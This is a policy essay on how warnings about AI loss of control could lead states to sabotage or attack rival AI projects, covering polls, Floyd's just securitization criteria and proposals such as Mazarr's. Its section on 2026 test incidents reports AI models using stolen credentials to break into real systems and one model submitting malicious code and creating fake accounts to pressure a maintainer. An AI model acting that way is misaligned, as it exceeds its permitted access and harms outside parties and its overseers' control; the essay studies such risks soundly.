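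These experiments cannot separate fear of a runaway AI from fear of China. A better experiment would vary both the country and whether its engineers could control the system. If many people would bomb a Chinese laboratory with a well-controlled AI but spare a British one whose AI was about to escape, loss of control would have little to do with their choice.

Larger surveys suggest that people who worry about AI may still want their own military to have it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses, though fully autonomous lethal force still made people uneasy. The survey cannot show that fear caused the support. Some people might want protection from enemies' AI, and others might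 believe AI is powerful, which would make it seem both risky and useful.

Competition from a rival can also change public opinion. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. These views shifted when pollsters told respondents that another country was probably building them.

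Americans seem less willing to accept emergency powers at home. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults taken in February 2026, during a dispute over whether Anthropic could restrict military uses of its AI. In that poll, 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, and 35 percent were in favor. Respondents might have answered differently if asked about a runaway AI. Ordinary regulation is popular. In a June and July survey reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

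### Alarm among national security professionals

A decision on covert sabotage would depend much more on security officials than on voters. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 people who work on national security. The institute's summary, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, reports that 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI.

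The comparison is more informative than an estimate of the risk alone because it shows what people would give up. Most of these professionals seem to have accepted that advanced AI poses a grave danger, and they preferred more caution in developing it. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, complain that this judgment has not been enough to make institutions act. In the terms of Roe's study of the Iraq war, the audience has identified a threat but has not mobilized against it.

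Respondents disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. This supports the critics who doubt that a state following MAIM would know when to strike. But the sample is small, and the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns for limits on AI. The survey also closed before AI models escaped from several tests in 2026.

### The test incidents of 2026

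In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had found a way onto the internet. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, because this helped them complete the test. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The company explained in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged the behavior misaligned and reckless because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their models, according to CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

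On Stix and colleagues' scale, these incidents look most like deviations, the mildest grade, because the models were pursuing goals people had given them and the companies could still stop them. But outsiders had suffered real intrusions that nobody had ordered, which made warnings about loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction.

The British government responded to an incident of its own as a safety investigator would, much like an agency looking into an aircraft fault. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", published in October, the institute said that no harm had resulted and described replaying the scenario to find out what influenced the model. Telling the model that its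 target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treated the matter as a consumer protection issue. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, among other things. It was using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

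CSIS made the OpenAI incident part of an argument about China. Its account of the Taiwan game begins with the break-in at Hugging Face and a speech Xi Jinping gave a day later about Chinese leadership in AI, and calls the two events signs of a new age of cyber strategy. Although an American company had failed to contain its own models, CSIS advised Congress to prepare for Chinese hackers. It recommended defensive measures, including better information sharing, money for state and local cybersecurity, and closer tracking of how adversaries use AI, and did not propose attacking a Chinese laboratory.

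No government is known to have responded to the incidents by threatening force against a foreign AI project. The Next Web reported that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies objected to China taking American technology, and their complaint did not depend on fear that a Chinese system would escape.

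### Measures against American companies

The strongest American measure came before the public knew about any of these incidents. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in *Lawfare* concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

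Forcing a company to withdraw its main products is plausibly an extraordinary measure, but it passes Floyd's test as a securitization of loss of control only if officials also justified it by that danger. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign users, so the choice of law suggests that officials were worried about who might use the models. That choice is weak evidence of motive, because officials in a hurry may use whatever power they have. The purpose of the access framework is also hard to check. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

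Early access to models fits Bigo's account of security better than Wæver's. Officials can inspect each new model before release, and companies can come to treat this as routine, without anyone publicly declaring AI a threat to human survival. Officials could use the same inspections to look for dangerous cyber abilities, signs of misalignment or military uses, so the inspections do not show which threat the government has accepted as real.

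The bills before Congress are easier to assess because their texts are public. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

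The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing loss of control, since it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems during a test. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay if its sponsors believe that survival is at stake. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

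These measures amount to partial securitization at most. The Commerce Department took an unusual step, but its link to loss of control is unproven. Other American and British officials have mostly relied on tests, subpoenas and proposed legislation. Congress has taken the danger seriously enough to consider strong regulation but has not yet accepted any of the three proposals.

All these measures apply to companies that the American government can regulate, and they carry no risk of war. This is mildly reassuring, since a government that can require safety at home has less need for drastic action abroad. But officials would naturally use the safer and easier tools first, so these measures are not evidence that they have ruled out force. Domestic limits might even make an attack easier to justify later, because a president who had restrained American laboratories could more plausibly demand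 that China restrain its own.

The incidents were also easier to handle than the one in RAND's exercise, because American companies disclosed what their models had done. If a Chinese company's model broke into an American power grid during a test, American investigators would first see an intrusion from China. The Chinese company might not explain it, and the investigators could easily mistake the accident for preparation for war.

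## Ways to warn about loss of control without justifying attack

American investigators who traced an intrusion to China would interpret it partly through the warnings they had heard. People who warn about loss of control can choose what they say is in danger, whom they blame and what they ask for, although they cannot decide how a government will react. Several proposals could make warnings safer by interrupting the sequence from warning to attack at different steps.

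### Regulating AI as an ordinary risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want officials to accept that AI is dangerous but to respond with risk-based framing and precautions, rather than let that acceptance lead to a doctrine of preventive attack. In the long run they would like AI to become a matter for normal politics. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers of models above a certain threshold report on their training and test results. Makers of drugs and aircraft meet similar requirements without anyone declaring an emergency. But they think a government or international agency would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

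Lawmakers have already begun to address loss of control through ordinary legislation. Stix and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's AI Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Officials who enforce such laws deal with companies in their own jurisdiction and have no reason to look for targets to attack abroad.

The main objection is that regulation may be too slow. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, but no one would be left to learn from an AI accident that killed everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that rules must keep pace with AI without exceptional measures, but they do not explain how. Ordinary law can partly solve this problem by authorizing quick action in advance. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator used its existing powers to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second fatal crash. A legislature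 could let an AI regulator stop a training run just as quickly. This would not help with foreign laboratories, which are the ones a state might be tempted to attack.

Describing AI as a risk rather than a threat does not rule out war. In the debate that follows Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, Roe points out that the case for invading Iraq used both kinds of argument. It presented Saddam Hussein's future weapons as a threat to his neighbors, and it also cited the risk that unknown terrorists would obtain some of them at an unknown time. A president could likewise justify bombing a data center as a precaution.

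Routine measures can be harder to end than emergency ones. Fiona de Londras, a law professor, describes how, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing. The changes were designed to be permanent, and she does not expect them to be reversed. An office that monitored foreign data centers might last just as long, and its files would be useful to anyone planning sabotage. Describing loss of control as a risk is still a safer starting point than talking about an enemy, but the speaker needs to say which precautions are acceptable.

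### Speaking for humanity

A speaker can try to influence doctrine by saying that humanity is in danger and asking rival powers to restrain themselves together. Sears's work suggests that great powers cooperate more readily when they see a danger as a threat to humanity. But as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge, this approach depends on the major powers agreeing. If they don't, one of them may claim to act for everyone.

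Floyd's work on climate change shows how such a claim could be defended. *Solar Geoengineering* (Floyd, 2023) considers whether one state could justifiably cool the planet without anyone's permission, for example by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. One earlier proposal would require the Security Council's approval, but Floyd requires neither a legitimate authority nor the consent of the people being rescued. She argues that her other conditions, including a sincere intention to help, already guard against abuse. She also thinks consent would mostly protect the rescuer, because people who had agreed would have little ground to complain if the plan went wrong. On her account, even an undemocratic state could in principle act justifiably.

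Floyd writes about geoengineering rather than AI, and she notes that geoengineering involves no combat or intentional killing. But a government that had destroyed a foreign laboratory could use her reasoning to claim that it had rescued the whole world, including the country it bombed. It is therefore safer for those who warn on humanity's behalf to say who should decide what to do. For example, "Washington and Beijing should agree on limits and inspect each other's laboratories" gives a government less excuse to act alone than "somebody must act before it is too late".

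### Mazarr's programme and the Rideout strategy

Mazarr tries to reduce the incentive to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. His alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
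- The United States would learn as much as it could about foreign AI programs. It would build ways to detect loss of control and to trace attacks.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make both its AI industry and its wider society harder to disable, by dispersing and hardening data centers, protecting infrastructure and preparing to operate with damaged systems.

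Mazarr considers the last element the most important. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. If neither country could cripple the other's AI industry, their promises not to attack would be easier to believe. Otherwise each side might be tempted to sabotage the other, as in Root's simplest model.

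Mazarr treats escaped AI as one of many separate dangers that will accumulate, alongside terrorism and cybercrime. He thought the first serious incidents might come within months, and the intrusions during tests in 2026 fit that forecast fairly well. Bombing a rival would do little about such incidents, which could begin in any country. Better detection and stronger networks would help wherever an incident began.

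This approach works less well for an escape that nobody can reverse. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI could attack. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) add measures that might prevent an escape, such as protecting model weights and building a stronger safety culture. But a government that expects an escaped system to kill everyone will not be satisfied with a sturdier power grid. Mazarr's third element might even make an escape more likely, since two countries determined not to fall behind each other may both hurry.

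A second RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), has similar aims. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to keep the country's long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Washington could do most of this without China's agreement, which is an advantage over Mazarr's exchange of promises.

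An escaped AI would have more trouble penetrating hardened networks, but the Rideout strategy would not give engineers more time to learn how to control their systems. The dispersed data centers in both proposals might also give an escaped system more places to run and make it harder to isolate.

### Floyd's criteria for just securitization

Floyd adapts the principles of just war to emergency measures in general, so that citizens can judge a government's claims and officials can check their own. In the *Symposium introduction* she lists five criteria for starting a securitization:

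1. There is a real and sufficiently probable danger to something's survival or essential character.
2. The thing in danger deserves protection because it serves basic human needs. A state must also respect the needs of outsiders.
3. The actor sincerely intends to protect the thing it has named.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm, counting only the good of removing the stated danger.
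5. The emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Further rules require officials to use the least harmful effective measures, respect certain human rights and stop once the danger has passed.

Suppose two advisers give a president the same evidence that a Chinese AI project might escape control. The first wants both countries to pause such work and admit inspectors. The second, like Hendrycks and colleagues, wants the United States to be ready to sabotage the project.

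| Criterion | Verified pause | Licence to sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | Depends on the evidence about AI in general | Also depends on the state of one foreign project |
| Worthy of protection | Humanity qualifies | Humanity qualifies |
| Sincere intention | Easier to believe, because American laboratories stop too | Doubtful if American laboratories carry on |
| More good than harm | Delays the benefits of AI and requires intrusive inspections | Could cause deaths, hasty rebuilding or war |
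| Better than alternatives | Plausible if inspectors can detect cheating | Hard to show while a pause remains possible |

The pause does much better, and if the two countries agreed to it by treaty and their legislatures approved it, it might not count as an emergency measure. The fourth criterion is particularly useful against sabotage, because a president who cited the danger of runaway AI could not count the military benefit of holding China back. The president could instead cite the fear of domination, since for Floyd a danger to a country's essential character is enough. But the third criterion would hold the president to the danger they declared, which is stricter than MAIM's claim that survival is at stake either way.

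The criteria are weaker constraints when extinction is at stake. About eight billion people are alive, so sabotage that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War, so the fourth criterion could permit a terrible war. The fifth would then have to provide most of the restraint, and it depends on a prediction about how well the alternatives would work. Floyd allows a government to take emergency measures without first trying the alternatives, as long as the evidence suggests that the alternatives would work less well.

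The requirement to try alternatives first applies only to deciding when emergency measures become a duty, and even there *When is securitization morally required* makes an exception. A government with missiles flying toward it need not try diplomacy before shooting them down. Officials might compare an AI about to escape to a missile in flight, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a laboratory is losing control, whereas radar can track a missile.

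In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) similarly criticizes Floyd for relying on the identification of real threats, although states are usually very uncertain about one another's abilities and intentions. Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials in an emergency would have time for Floyd's questions, or would even admit that they were securitizing anything. Floyd replies that in 2020 a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson's first advice that people with coronavirus symptoms should stay at home and Britain's legal lockdown. An AI crisis might not allow that much time, so the criteria would be most useful when officials write a doctrine, perhaps years before they have to act on it.

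### Saying less

Silence would stop the sequence at its first step, which is why it appeals in Clark's dilemma. But officials who hear no warning also have less reason to restrain their own laboratories. In the earlier worked example, silence makes attacking a trusted rival slightly less attractive than a warning that convinces both sides does, but it makes attacking a feared rival much more attractive.

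Company leaders and a Chinese party journal have already warned about loss of control, so silence is hardly possible now. Careful scientists could still play down the danger, but officials would then hear mostly from people who describe it as a contest with an enemy. Scientists who had said less than they believed would also find it harder to win trust after a serious accident.

Nuclear winter is the best-known case in which a frightening scientific warning may have helped arms control. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause months of severe cold. Soviet scientists got similar results from their own models. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In a 2000 interview,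 Mikhail Gorbachev called the knowledge of nuclear winter "a great stimulus to us" to act.

The warning's effect is disputed. Gorbachev was looking back after more than a decade, and he had other reasons to want agreements, including a weak economy and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. President Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, before the treaty, that the cooling would be milder than the first studies had suggested. The Pentagon had told Congress in 1985 that the findings supported its existing policies, including missile defence. The warning probably helped leaders who already wanted smaller arsenals, but there is little sign that it persuaded others.

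The prospect of nuclear winter also gave leaders a reason not to attack, because even an unanswered first strike might ruin the country that launched it. A warning about loss of control can encourage an attack by making it seem dangerous to wait. Scientists could partly correct this by adding that sabotage might itself cause an AI to escape control, but this would not deter everyone. Sagan recognized that a planner might consider launching a nuclear strike small enough to avoid the climatic effects, and a government might convince itself that its sabotage was too precise to cause an escape.

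### Two wordings of one warning

Suppose an adviser believes there is a one in ten chance that a Chinese project to automate AI research will produce a system that nobody can stop. An American project of the same kind is a few months behind. The adviser could write:

> China is racing to build a machine that has a one in ten chance of escaping and destroying our country. The president must be free to stop it by any means.

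Or the adviser could write:

> Projects in China and the United States each have a one in ten chance of producing a system that nobody can stop, which would endanger people everywhere. Both governments should pause this work and let inspectors confirm that both have paused. Sabotage could make an escape more likely.

Both versions give the same estimate for the Chinese project, and the second is no more reassuring.

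| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The United States | People everywhere |
| Named enemy | China | None, though it names both projects |
| Requested measure | Any means the president chooses | A pause with inspections |
| Effect on American laboratories | None | They stop too |
| What would end the emergency | Not stated | Reliable evidence that people can control such systems, though the adviser should say so |

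The measure the adviser requests probably matters most. If the adviser replaced "our country" with "humanity" in the first wording, the president would still be free to bomb the laboratory. Removing the accusation against China as well would bring the message close to Yudkowsky's 2023 argument for air strikes. If the adviser kept the accusation but asked only for a joint pause, the message would not authorize an attack, although the accusation would make Beijing less likely to agree.

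Real warnings often mix appeals to a shared danger with appeals to national rivalry. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguishes the rivalry between great powers from a race toward superintelligence that is "not nation against nation, but humanity against time". He warns that confusing the two invites catastrophe. But he also says that America must dominate the great-power rivalry, and Chinese officials may pay more attention to that statement than to his distinction.

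The second wording leaves out what should happen if China refuses to pause. A president might decide that a refusal justified an air strike, so the adviser should suggest a peaceful response, such as tighter limits on chip sales. The adviser should also point out that a refusal would not show that the Chinese system was any closer to escaping.
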